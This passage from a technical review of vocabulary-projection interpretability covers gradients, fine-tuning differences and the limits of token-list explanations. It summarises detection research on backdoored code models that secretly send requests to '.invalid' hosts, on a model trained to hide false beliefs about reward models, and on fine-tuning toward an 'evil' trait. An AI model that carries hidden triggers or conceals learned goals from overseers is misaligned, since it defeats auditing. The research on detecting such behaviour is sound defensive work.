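| Fine-tuning, layer 0 | 96.4% | 7.5% | 10.1% | 199.8 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100% | 46.1% | 5.6% | 103.4 |
| MEND | 71.4% | 17.6% | 7.7% | 95.0 |
| ROME | 99.4% | 71.9% | 10.9% | 137.4 |
| MEMIT | 79.4% | 40.7% | 11.0% | 93.6 |
| Forward pass shifting | 99.4% | 41.6% | 6.0% | 93.7 |

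The method has almost the same strengths and weaknesses as fine-tuning in the same layer, which suggests that u_t and z capture most of what the gradient does there.

The method is less convincing as a way of editing facts. On the edited prompt, the layer's output changes by η |z|² u_t, which directly raises the target's logit, so a large enough η should almost guarantee success. On another prompt with activations z′, the output changes by η (z · z′) u_t. Any prompt that activates similar neurons therefore also has its output shifted towards "Paris", which explains why accuracy on related facts fell by nearly half. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their results may blur the difference between editing knowledge and shifting outputs.

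Editing success is also weak evidence about where a model stores a fact. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned different parts of three newer models and could insert new answers almost perfectly by tuning nearly any module in any layer. They also found that earlier studies had underrated fine-tuning because they trained on each fact until the model learned it, then moved to the next, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Going through all 1,000 facts repeatedly raised the success rate of one fine-tuning method on Llama-3-8B from 75.3% to 99.7%.

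### Attention layers

*Backward Lens* leaves out attention, but the outer products work the same way there. W_U can project the inputs of a head's query, key and value matrices and the error vectors of its output matrix. Katz and Wolf (2024), in *Reversed Attention*, worked out the gradients and found that the backward pass also produces a map of token pairs. Write δ_i for the error vector at position i, and e_ij = δ_i · W_VO x_j for the amount by which the loss would rise if the head attended more to position j. Up to a constant, the map is

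r_ij = a_ij (e_ij − Σ_k a_ik e_ik)

A negative value means position j is a better source than the head's current average, so gradient descent raises its attention score. Katz and Wolf gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of" with "Florence" as the target. In the head with the largest map values, the update would increase attention to "Italy" and decrease attention to "France". The map can be read without vocabulary projection because its rows and columns already correspond to tokens in the prompt.

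### Other optimisers and longer training

Katz and colleagues studied a single step of plain gradient descent on one prompt. Real training runs use many texts and steps, usually with an optimiser that rescales the gradient before subtracting it. Katz and colleagues also left normalisation out of their derivation, although they measured the error vectors in complete models.

Adam, the most common optimiser, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step, this leaves little more than the entry's sign. For a single token, the signs of δ xᵀ are the outer product of the signs of δ and the signs of x, so the update still has rank 1. If the entries of δ are roughly normally distributed, the vector of their signs has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with δ, so the two should have similar token lists. With several tokens, the signs of the summed gradient no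 longer factor this way, and the update's rank can exceed n.

Muon, a newer optimiser, keeps the gradient's singular directions but gives minor ones the same strength as major ones. Without momentum from earlier steps, its update is still a combination of the same n inputs and error vectors. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this equal weighting helps models learn rare facts. In a model with 160 million parameters, using Muon only for the feed-forward, value and output matrices gave nearly all of its benefit over Adam. The paper does not project the updates into vocabulary space, so it doesn't test whether the token lists remain readable.

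For many steps of plain gradient descent, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived formulas for the weights early in training. Their model has only attention layers and gives each token its own dimension, so its weight matrices are tables of token pairs from the start. At first, all V tokens have a probability of 1/V. Adding up the outer products over the training text, with P(i) for the frequency of token i, then gives an output matrix close to sη B after s steps, where

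B_ij = P(i) P(j follows i) − P(i)/V

This is a table of which tokens follow which. In a three-layer model trained on children's stories, "red" had high values for "truck" and "ball". With the larger of two learning rates, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights was at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and still above 0.7 after 100. Im and colleagues also compared the formulas with Pythia-1.4B, using correlations between tokens instead of the weights themselves. The match was strong early in training, then weakened, starting in the earlier layers. Pythia's developers trained it with Adam, so simple token associations don't seem to depend on plain gradient descent.

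In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested whether error vectors affect what a model learns over many steps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers and measured how far −δ pointed along an "evil" direction, calculated from the difference between the model's activations on evil and harmless answers. Forcing this component to be positive or negative during training changed how evil the model became in the expected way. But removing it did not disable either of two methods that protect a model from learning the trait, so it is only part of the explanation.

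The alignment was also tiny. Adding neutral prompts to the training data did little to stop the trait, even though the average cosine similarity was then only 0.0145. A component that small would hardly affect a top-token list, but it can add up over hundreds of steps. For a long training run, it therefore makes more sense to project the total weight change than a single step's gradient.

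## Fine-tuning changes read as tokens

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small amount of text for a particular purpose. If W_0 is a weight matrix before fine-tuning and W_1 is the same matrix afterwards, the difference

ΔW = W_1 − W_0

is the sum of all the steps that the optimiser took. People often use models that somebody else has fine-tuned, without access to the training data. If the token lists for ΔW were readable, they could find out what the training changed without running the model.

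### Reading a weight difference

One can project a weight difference in several ways:

- By columns. In the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, column j of ΔW is the change Δv_j in a neuron's value vector, and W_U Δv_j gives its token list. For matrices that read from the residual stream, one projects the rows instead.
- By singular vectors. The singular value decomposition splits ΔW into parts σ_i p_i q_iᵀ. One projects the output directions p_i with the largest σ_i.
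- By changed output. One runs the embedding e_s of a chosen token through the layer with the old and the new weights, and projects the difference F_1(e_s) − F_0(e_s).

The signs are arbitrary, as with the singular vectors of a head's W_VO, and this can hide the direction of a change. Suppose fine-tuning adds a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) to a head's W_VO. This matrix equals 2 p qᵀ with p = (0, 1) and q = (1, 0), but also with p = (0, −1) and q = (−1, 0). In the Paris and Rome example, the first version of p has Paris at the top of its list and the second has Rome. Someone who projects only p can see that the update affects the choice between the two cities, but not which one it favours.

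The changed output has a definite sign. For example, if the embedding of France is (1, 0), the changed output is (0, 2), which raises the score for Paris. However, the method requires choosing the tokens in advance and, like token-pair tables, relies on bare embeddings.

### Film reviews

In 2022, Dar and colleagues fine-tuned three layers of GPT-2 to classify film reviews, then projected the changes in randomly chosen weight vectors from those layers into vocabulary space. Many of the resulting token lists had words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence" at the top or bottom. These words appeared for the query, key and value matrices and the feed-forward keys, which all read from the residual stream, but not for the feed-forward value vectors or the attention output matrices, which write to it.

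Dar and colleagues found this curious, but the form of the gradients suggests an explanation. Gradient steps add multiples of a layer's inputs to its keys. These inputs came from film reviews, so the keys would probably pick up film vocabulary whatever the task was. The value vectors change along the error vectors, which came from a new two-class output layer. This layer replaced the unembedding, so nothing tied the error vectors to token vectors. If this is right, the lists partly reflect the training text rather than what the model learned to do with it. Fine-tuning on the same reviews with random labels would show how much of the lists is due to the text.

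### A page of tokens for each model

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) ran a much larger test that included clean models for comparison. Bulut fine-tuned 1,520 copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small open-weight model, to write code that sends web requests. Some had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. With the main backdoor, the generated code contacts a host ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test", and nobody can register a domain with either ending.

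A script turns each weight difference into a page with 80 rows of tokens, without running any text through the models. Half of the rows come from the feed-forward columns that changed most and from singular vectors, 16 for each matrix that writes to the residual stream. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the script ranks tokens by the absolute size of their scores. These directions cover only part of the change. In three trial models, 16 singular vectors captured 15–19% of the squared size of the change to a feed-forward output matrix in the median layer.

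The other half uses the changed output of the last feed-forward layer. The script takes the 115 distinct tokens that occur in the answers to six example tasks, and for each token s it calculates

W_U [γ ⊙ (F_1(e_s) − F_0(e_s))]

It then lists the five tokens with the highest scores. In one backdoored model, the top token in the row for "test" is "invalid", which scores nine standard deviations above the average token, and the other four are variants of the same word. None of 22 clean fine-tunes had "invalid" among the top five for "test". Gemma's tied embeddings help because a vector like the embedding of "test" can occur both where the model has just read "test" and where it is about to write it.

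GPT-6 Astra, a large commercial model, then read the page and a brief of a few sentences on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The fine-tuned model counted as flagged if GPT-6 Astra gave a probability above 50% that it did something security-relevant that the brief did not cover.

For comparison, Bulut gave GPT-6 Astra a similar page made from the models' outputs. A script ran the original and fine-tuned models on each of the six example tasks and its answer, without the secret phrase, for a total of only twelve runs. It then listed tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely.

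| Models | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, full fine-tuning | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored, LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean, LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

For full fine-tuning, the weights did nearly as well as the outputs (40 versus 46, not a statistically significant difference). GPT-6 Astra also described the change correctly in all 40 cases. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 models, but it flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were removed. When the brief allowed the new host, it flagged only one. So its verdicts depended on the projected tokens and on whether they fitted the brief.

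Another control tested whether a page might simply show words from the training text. Bulut fine-tuned clean models on answers that contained ".invalid" hosts just as often, but only where the task asked for them. Only 2 of the 736 pages for these models listed a form of "invalid". The original model could already write these hosts on request, so there was little to learn. These projections rarely showed words that a model had merely seen in training, unlike what may have happened with the film reviews.

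### How much the projection contributes

The success is mostly due to the projection, not to the language model that read the page. In an earlier pilot study, Bulut gave a leading language model the weights themselves and let it write its own analysis code. It flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models when it judged each one alone.

A simple rule applied to the finished page did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. The rule flags a model if the page has a row where a token from a host or path strongly raises a word absent from the example answers. It also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Averaged over all conditions in the main comparison, including different briefs, the rule was right 88.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 92.8%, which is not a significant difference.

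The page was less useful for changes that Bulut had not designed it for:

| Hidden change | Flagged from weights |
|---|---|
| requests go to a host ending in ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| requests go to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| the code sends an additional request | 6 of 15 |
| one character of the host name differs | 0 of 12 |
| harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

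The method seems to work best when the new behaviour replaces a whole token and the replaced token is among the 115 the script examines. In a small test on Gemma 3 1B, it flagged 9 of 9 backdoored models and 0 of 27 clean ones, so the result is not limited to the smallest model. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knows it.

The page can't show the secret phrase, because the script examines one token at a time without context. For the same reason, the script can find a backdoor only if the new behaviour has some effect when the phrase is absent. The output comparison also has this limitation.

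### Why the adapter result matters

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a change ΔW = B A, where B and A are thin matrices. The resulting adapter is a small file, so it is a convenient way to share a fine-tuned model, and a weight-reading method that misses backdoors in adapters misses a common case. The output comparison flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters, so the hidden behaviour was detectable. A page with nothing suspicious on it is therefore weak evidence that an adapter is safe.

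Bulut's adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last feed-forward layer stayed the same and half of each page was empty. The other half, with the singular vectors, listed a form of "invalid" for 7 of the 48 adapters. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of those 7.

The adapters had ranks of 8 and 16, so the change in what each head writes for a given input has rank at most 16. The 16 singular vectors cover all of that change, so having too few of them can't be the reason. Some of the change may lie in where the heads attend, which the page leaves out. The heads may also write vectors that only later layers turn into a preference for "invalid". Projecting the same singular vectors with the Jacobian lens would help test this second explanation.

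### Toxicity after preference training

The effect of fine-tuning can also be spread so thinly that no single weight vector shows it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text more likely and the other less likely, relative to the original model. DPO reduced GPT-2 Medium's average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

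Before DPO training, Lee and colleagues picked out 128 value vectors that pointed along a direction separating toxic from harmless comments. Several had token lists full of insults or swear words. Subtracting just one of these vectors from the residual stream in the last layer lowered the toxicity score to 0.305. Yet DPO hardly changed them. Weights throughout the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original weights, so the token lists would look almost the same after training.

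The main change was in how active these neurons were. If a neuron's value vector changes from v_0 to v_1 and its activation from z_0 to z_1, its output changes by

z_1 v_1 − z_0 v_0 = z_0 (v_1 − v_0) + (z_1 − z_0) v_1

Projecting the neuron's output weights shows only the change in v. For the toxic neurons, that change is close to zero, and the second term matters more. These neurons became less active because small changes in earlier layers shifted the residual stream away from their keys.

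Even the signs of those earlier changes are misleading. Lee and colleagues found that most value vectors in the layers just before a toxic neuron had moved in the direction opposite to the shift. These changes still produce the shift because most neurons are inactive on any given token, and their slightly negative GELU activations reverse the changes. Suppose that 200 neurons each change their value vector by (0, 0.1) and have an activation of −0.1. Each change has Paris at the top of its token list, but together they add (0, −2) to the layer's output, which reduces Paris's lead over Rome by 4.

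Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place and makes the model bypass them. They tested this by multiplying the keys of seven such neurons by ten, which raised the toxicity score to 0.458, about its original level. The neurons can therefore still produce toxic text, but the test doesn't establish that bypassing them explains most of the improvement, because strengthening toxic neurons might make any version of the model more toxic.

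In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation more directly. They took the original model, set the activations of the toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, and left all other neurons alone. They selected one group of toxic neurons by whether any of a neuron's ten nearest tokens was toxic, and another by similarity to the toxicity direction. The table shows how much of DPO's improvement each group reproduced.

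| Model | Neurons with toxic tokens | Share of DPO's effect | Share for the 256 most similar neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 59 | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 0.6% | 16.5% |

So the neurons that a search of token lists would find account for little of the change, especially in the newer models. The rest was spread over the feed-forward layers. After DPO, 52–58% of all neurons wrote less along the toxicity direction, and the others wrote more. Setting all the neurons that wrote less to their post-DPO activations in the original model reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in the other two models. This is partly because the selection leaves out every neuron that wrote more.

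Some of the neurons that helped reduce toxicity have toxic words at the bottom of their token lists, and DPO increased their activations. A search of only the top tokens would miss these neurons. Reading both ends of every list would still not reveal the overall effect, because most individual contributions were small. Measuring that effect requires running the models on real inputs and adding up the changes.

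### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, leave out the weights and compare the logits of the two models on ordinary text. For every token w at every position, they calculate

d(w) = logit(w) in the fine-tuned model − logit(w) in the original model

To compare a fine-tuned model with the original, one method takes the 100 tokens whose logits increase most at each position, counts how often each token appears in these sets, and lists the most frequent ones. The first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts are usually enough. The arbitrary offset in the logits doesn't affect this ranking. The logit differences include every indirect effect of fine-tuning, whichever weights have changed.

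The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model had then been trained to hide these beliefs. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of them. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense, and "chocolate" was among the 100 most increased tokens at 12.5% of positions in general web text.

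Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them, and some matches are loose, such as "Tech" for a belief about discussions of technology. A token also indicates only the topic of a belief. A reader couldn't tell from "chocolate" alone what the model believed about chocolate or reward models.

The list also depends on the text. With multilingual text instead of English web pages, it filled with colour words, which fit a belief about Spanish answers. Another model had learned to play a guessing game without saying the secret word "smile", and its list included "photos" and "selfies". Diff Mining can therefore detect changes too small to appear in a model's output.

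Unlike weight projection, Diff Mining requires running both models on suitable text and recording their logits for the whole vocabulary. The models also have to split text into the same tokens. But Diff Mining doesn't require access to the weights or a guess about which matrix or layer holds the change.

### Trained readers

A model can learn from examples to describe weight differences. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,660 versions of a model, each to bring up a known topic only after a secret code. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these versions name its topic when asked.

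On 100 new versions of Qwen3-4B, a judge model rated the answers given with the adapter 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Answers from the fine-tuned models when asked directly, without the adapter, scored 1.21, and guesses based on their answers to 20 questions scored 1.38. The adapter still scored at least 4.58 when an invisible character replaced the code. In a second experiment, an adapter trained on 8,760 versions that had learned to write about particular news events reconstructed the headlines with a score of 4.22.

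These readers can produce whole phrases and sentences, which a token list can't, but they were useful only for the kind of change they were trained to describe. The topic reader scored 1.25 on news headlines and the news reader scored 1.22 on hidden topics, close to the scores for asking directly. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, but these got 0 of 100 right in each of five models. Like Bulut's page, the method found the hidden behaviour but not its trigger.

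Projection needs no training examples, whereas Goel and colleagues needed thousands of models with known answers, all fine-tuned from the same original model. They also have to run the fine-tuned model to get a description. They leave open whether their adapters respond to the changed weights or to the activations those weights produce.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, trained a reader that works from LoRA weights alone, without the original model. Such a reader has to deal with the fact that many pairs of matrices give the same ΔW. For any invertible matrix R,

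B A = (B R)(R⁻¹ A)

so the columns of B have no fixed meaning, and projecting them one by one could give different lists for identical adapters. Han and colleagues first convert each update to a standard form, using a singular value decomposition, and then feed the parts to a transformer. It performed well at classifying adapters by their attributes and at predicting their performance.

This makes it more likely that the method on Bulut's page missed the adapter backdoors because of how it decoded the weights, not because the weights lacked the information. But a classifier can only choose among the attributes in its training data, whereas projection showed the word "invalid" in the full fine-tunes without being trained on any backdoored examples.

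## When a list of top tokens counts as an explanation

If "oven", "dough", "flour" and "bake" are at the top of a neuron's token list, it is tempting to conclude that the neuron helps the model write about baking. This conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. W_U can decode vectors from the neuron's layer.
2. The tokens at the top of the list represent the whole vector.
3. The theme comes from the neuron, rather than from W_U or the person reading the list.
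4. The neuron raises the scores of baking words on real inputs, often and strongly enough to matter.

A neuron can meet three of these conditions and fail the remaining one, so each needs its own test.

### Whether W_U can decode the vector

According to Zhang and colleagues, the main limitation of vocabulary projection is the assumption that intermediate vectors share a space with the output vocabulary. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) tests how far this assumption holds in 12-layer models of GPT-2 Small's design. Oskin trained nine models from different random starts, five of them successfully. For each attention and feed-forward layer, Oskin projected the output into vocabulary space and measured the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final logits. An angle of 0° means the two agree perfectly, and 90° means they are unrelated.

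The angle between attention outputs and the final logits was 75–96° in every layer. For feed-forward outputs, the angle stayed near 85° through most of the model, then fell to about 55° over the last four layers.

The large angles seem useful to the model. When Oskin took the vectors that heads copy between positions and rotated them 10° towards the output direction, the loss rose 64 times as much as after random rotations of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector instead of mixing it with others, the two kinds of rotation did about equal damage. Oskin attributes this to attention averaging over positions, which would blur next-token predictions if the vectors already encoded them.

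However, W_U may still decode a layer's output when the angle is near 90°. A head that strongly raised the logits of a few wrong names would also have scores unlike the final logits. The angles do suggest that token lists from early and middle layers are a poor guide to the current prediction. To test a particular list, one can change the component's output in a running model and record which logits move, as TokenChange does for SAE features. If the logits that move are mostly those of the listed tokens, W_U decodes the vector well enough.

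### Ten tokens out of 256,000

Gemma-2-2B has 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a list of ten leaves out 99.996% of the scores. One way to measure how well the ten represent a vector v is to find the weighted sum of their token vectors that comes closest to v. With v̂ for that sum,

share = 1 − |v − v̂|² / |v|²

The share is 1 if the listed tokens account for all of v and 0 if they account for none of it.

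The figure needs a baseline because the list contains the tokens that fit v best. If Gemma's token vectors pointed in random directions in its 2,304 dimensions, the top ten tokens for a random v would account for about 8% of v's squared length, compared with 0.4% for ten arbitrary tokens. So a share of 10% would be weak evidence that a list represents a neuron.

Avrahamy and colleagues use a similar measure, called explained norm, with lengths instead of squared lengths. At the settings they chose for ROTATE, it was 0.72, so the part of a neuron's weight vector not captured by its channels had 28% of the vector's length, or about 8% of its squared length. But reaching 0.72 took up to 50 channels per weight vector, each with its own token list.

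A geometric share doesn't show whether the missing part affects the model's output. Testing this requires replacing the component's output with the reconstruction and running the model again, as McDougall and colleagues did for the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small. A similar test would be just as useful for neurons with clear lists of top tokens.

### Tokens that appear in many lists

A token's score is the length of u_w times the length of v times their cosine similarity. Tokens with long vectors therefore get extreme scores from many unrelated components.

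Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens whose vectors point in random directions and have equal lengths, except for a few longer ones. For a random v, an ordinary token ranks in the top 30 about 0.03% of the time. A token with a vector twice as long does so about 4% of the time, and one with a vector three times as long about 13% of the time.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that rare and less interpretable tokens in GPT-2 Small tend to have the longest vectors. The paper therefore subtracts the mean token vector and scales every token vector to the same length before ranking them.

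Too little training can also leave a token with a short vector. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* scores each token by what amounts to a measure of its vector's length, and treats tokens more than two standard deviations below the average as possibly under-trained. This rule flags 4.9% of the vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b, 2.2% in Gemma-2-2B and 3.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Many of the flagged Qwen tokens, including common Thai words and reserved entries that decode to nothing, have almost exactly the same minimal score. Tokens with such short vectors rarely appear near either end of a list.

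Scaling all token vectors to the same length removes this bias, but the score then measures how much v resembles each token's vector. The unscaled score is the change in the token's logit, apart from normalisation. For a claim about a component's effect, it's better to keep the unscaled scores and count how often each token appears in the lists of other components in the same layer. A token that appears in hundreds of those lists shouldn't count towards a theme.

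### Word fragments and missing words

Many concepts have no token of their own. Suppose a vocabulary splits "sourdough" into "sour" and "dough". A neuron that helps the model start this word raises the score of "sour", and a reader could mistake it for a neuron about taste. Some information has no word at all, such as the position of a repeated name in the Mary and John sentences.

A list can also seem unreadable because the reader doesn't know the language. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines steering vectors from fine-tuned models. For a model fine-tuned to behave safely, many of the top ten tokens were words for caution in English and other languages, which the researchers translated with a language model. Someone who read only English would have recognized fewer of these words and seen a weaker theme.

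Vocabulary size also matters. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Gemma-2-2B has five times as many, so a concept is more likely to have its own token in Gemma. A higher share of readable lists in Gemma would therefore not by itself show that its neurons are more specialised.

One way to test whether top tokens are word fragments is to amplify the component moderately and let the model write several tokens. If "sour" is the start of "sourdough", the model should write the full word. This only helps in finding a theme, because behavior under amplification is weak evidence of what the component does at its normal strength.

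### Themes from the unembedding matrix

Readable lists don't require a component at all. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* applies a singular value decomposition to W_U and ranks the tokens along each of the first 30 singular directions. These are some of the themes it found:

| Model | Themes | First singular value | Second singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | punctuation and common words; numerals; technical words such as "VALID" and "REQUIRED" | 21.8 | 11.4 |
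| Gemma-2-2B | English words printed with the old long s; French plural adjectives; adverbs such as "ironically" | 409.7 | 107.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Korean characters | 135.4 | 22.9 |

In Gemma, a vector along the first direction produces scores 3.8 times as large overall as a vector of the same length along the second, and about 13 times as large as one along the twentieth. A neuron that writes mainly along the twentieth direction and only slightly along the first could therefore have old spellings at the top of its list of top tokens.

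*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points out that directions are easier to connect with concepts in the embedding and unembedding matrices than inside the layers, because each vector in these matrices belongs to one token. This helps researchers study the matrices, but it also makes it easy to find a readable direction by accident.

The *Secret Dictionary* study takes the old spellings as a sign that Gemma's training data contained a lot of old printed text. They might also be rare tokens whose vectors changed little during training and stayed similar to one another. The top tokens in this list have an average cosine similarity of 0.88, which fits both explanations. The study doesn't centre W_U either, so its first direction probably includes much of the offset shared by all tokens, which the softmax cancels. But whatever the cause, the clusters don't depend on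 which neuron is studied. They are also nearly identical in Gemma's base and instruction-tuned versions, so finding the same theme in both wouldn't confirm that it comes from a neuron.

To test for this problem, one can centre W_U, remove the neuron's components along the most amplified directions and check whether the theme remains. If it disappears, the test isn't conclusive, because the theme may genuinely belong to one of those directions. One can then compare the neuron with random vectors that have the same average strength along each direction. If the theme appears as often in their lists, it isn't evidence of anything specific to the neuron.

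### Themes that readers find

In Geva and colleagues' annotation study, 16% of the top tokens of random vectors in GPT-2 fitted some pattern. Interpretations based on activating texts can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that a neuron in BERT can appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The same illusion occurs with linear combinations of activations, so studying other directions instead of single neurons doesn't avoid it. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to the narrow range of possible English sentences that common text collections cover.

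As *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) summarises the result, the neurons seemed to encode concepts within each dataset, but these concepts were entirely unrelated across datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that this illusion is less likely for neurons that promote one particular next token, because their role should depend less on the context. Each set of activating prompts it used came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. It notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations were all in one type of text.

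The token list for a weight vector doesn't depend on the dataset, so it avoids the problem of narrow text collections. The geometry of W_U is still a problem, because related tokens have similar vectors.

Using a language model as the reader doesn't solve this. In *Learning Coherent Representations* (2026), Claude judged lists of ten tokens for each of 256 features in two token embeddings. It rated about as many features interpretable as did a second measure, which checks whether a feature's top tokens are neighbours in an ordinary embedding. The paper says to take the numbers "with a grain of salt". The agreement is also limited evidence, because neighbouring tokens are what make random lists look meaningful.

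Readers should therefore get the component's list mixed with lists from random vectors, without knowing which is which, and should be free to answer that a list has no theme.

### Testing a name on new text

We can use a neuron's name to predict when the neuron will be active and what changing its activation will do. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did both in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using explanations from an earlier project in which GPT-4 had described about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL from the texts that activated them. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% with the highest-scoring explanations.

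On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test strings that matched its explanation, and 50% of the strings that activated it matched the explanation. A neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The average F1 score, which combines the two rates and is 1 at best, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for explanations paired with random neurons. So the explanations were informative, but relying on them would have led to many mistakes.

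The explanations' original scores did not predict their F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). The original scores measured how well GPT-4 could use each explanation to predict activations on ten text samples, five strongly activating and five random. If a neuron is active only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", five random samples will rarely include "2001", so the mistake usually goes unnoticed. Huang and colleagues avoided this by writing test sentences for what each explanation covers.

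Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers. For example, they ran the model on "The year after 2023 is" but gave some neurons the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. On most tasks, neurons with matching explanations changed the answers about as often as random ones, though they did better on tasks related to numbers. Neurons chosen by how closely their measured activations followed the relevant tokens did much better on all tasks, but it still took hundreds of them, and the researchers found no task where changing a single neuron was enough.

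These explanations came from texts, so the results don't show how well names based on token lists would do. But such names imply the same kinds of prediction. Later studies have adopted similar tests, with mixed results. Avrahamy and colleagues, for example, used this set-up as the basis for testing the faithfulness of their channels.

The names can be too vague to test. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. It therefore helps to decide what a name covers before collecting the test sentences.

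### Readable lists and important parts

A component can have a readable list and hardly affect the model, because the list doesn't depend on how often the component is active or how strongly it changes the logits. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found clear themes in the lists of some SAE features that were never active on the texts used to study them. A neuron that adds 2 to the logit of "oven" on one token in a million has a smaller average effect than one that adds 0.01 on every tenth token, but both could have the same list.

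A component can matter a great deal even if its list of top tokens is unreadable. Entropy neurons and heads that write for later components are examples. So researchers can't use readability to decide which components are worth studying.

A vector's top tokens do sometimes reflect its measured effect. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* checked by hand which of the top ten tokens were related to risk or safety, using steering vectors from layers 20 to 29. The share of related tokens roughly tracked the vectors' measured effects across layers. But this was for one task, and the vectors for the paper's other tasks didn't appear interpretable.

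### Lists as cheap hypotheses

Researchers who use token lists can reply that a list can be useful without proving anything, because it takes one matrix multiplication to produce and can suggest an experiment that nobody would otherwise have thought of. On this view, random lists with apparent themes lead to some wasted experiments but not to false conclusions, provided that researchers run the experiments.

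Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, use lists in this way. They studied why reasoning models make mistakes when a maths problem contains an irrelevant fact. For each of five models, they collected up to 20 problems that the model solved only without the added fact. From these they calculated two directions in the residual stream:

- The token-level direction compares the model's activations on the same written solution, with and without the irrelevant fact in the prompt. It uses the positions where the fact changes the next-token predictions most.
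- The sequence-level direction compares average activations over two solutions that the model wrote separately, one for each version of the problem.

The top tokens for the token-level direction included "also", "given" and "mention". In one model, the first four were "unrelated" and three spellings of "additionally". In another, the first four were Chinese and included words for "there is also" and "unrelated". The lists for the sequence-level direction were mostly fragments such as "ieber", "allet" and "icorn".

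The first set of lists suggested that the token-level direction represents mixing irrelevant facts into the solution. Fu and colleagues thought the sequence-level direction might represent overthinking, but they treated this as a hypothesis about behaviour because its lists were so unclear. They then edited the weights to remove whatever certain components write along each direction d:

W′ = (I − d dᵀ) W

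W is the output weights of a neuron or head, and I is the identity matrix. A language model judged which of two solutions relied more on the irrelevant fact, without being told which came from the edited model. It received each pair in both orders, and only consistent judgements counted.

| Edited direction | Judge found less reliance on the fact | Judge found more reliance | Change in solutions that repeat the fact's wording | Change in token efficiency on unaltered problems |
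|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | 51.6% | 4.4% | −77.5% | −0.5% |
| Sequence-level | 26.4% | 20.2% | −0.6% | +10.4% |

These results support both hypotheses, and neither result depends on how the lists looked. The readable lists correctly indicated what the token-level edit would change, but they would have been a bad reason to ignore the sequence-level direction. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the token-level edit raised accuracy on problems with irrelevant facts from 66.4% to 72.5%, and the sequence-level edit raised it to 72.6%.

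The two edits are imperfect controls for each other because the token-level edit changed, on average, a quarter of the neurons that wrote along its direction, while the sequence-level edit changed all the attention heads that wrote along its own. Editing the same components along random directions would separate the effect of a direction from the effect of editing those components.

### Checking one neuron

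Researchers could apply the tests above, in order, to the baking neuron. All the figures here are invented. The researchers picked the neuron at random from a layer of 10,000 before looking at its list of top tokens.

| Test | Baking neuron | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
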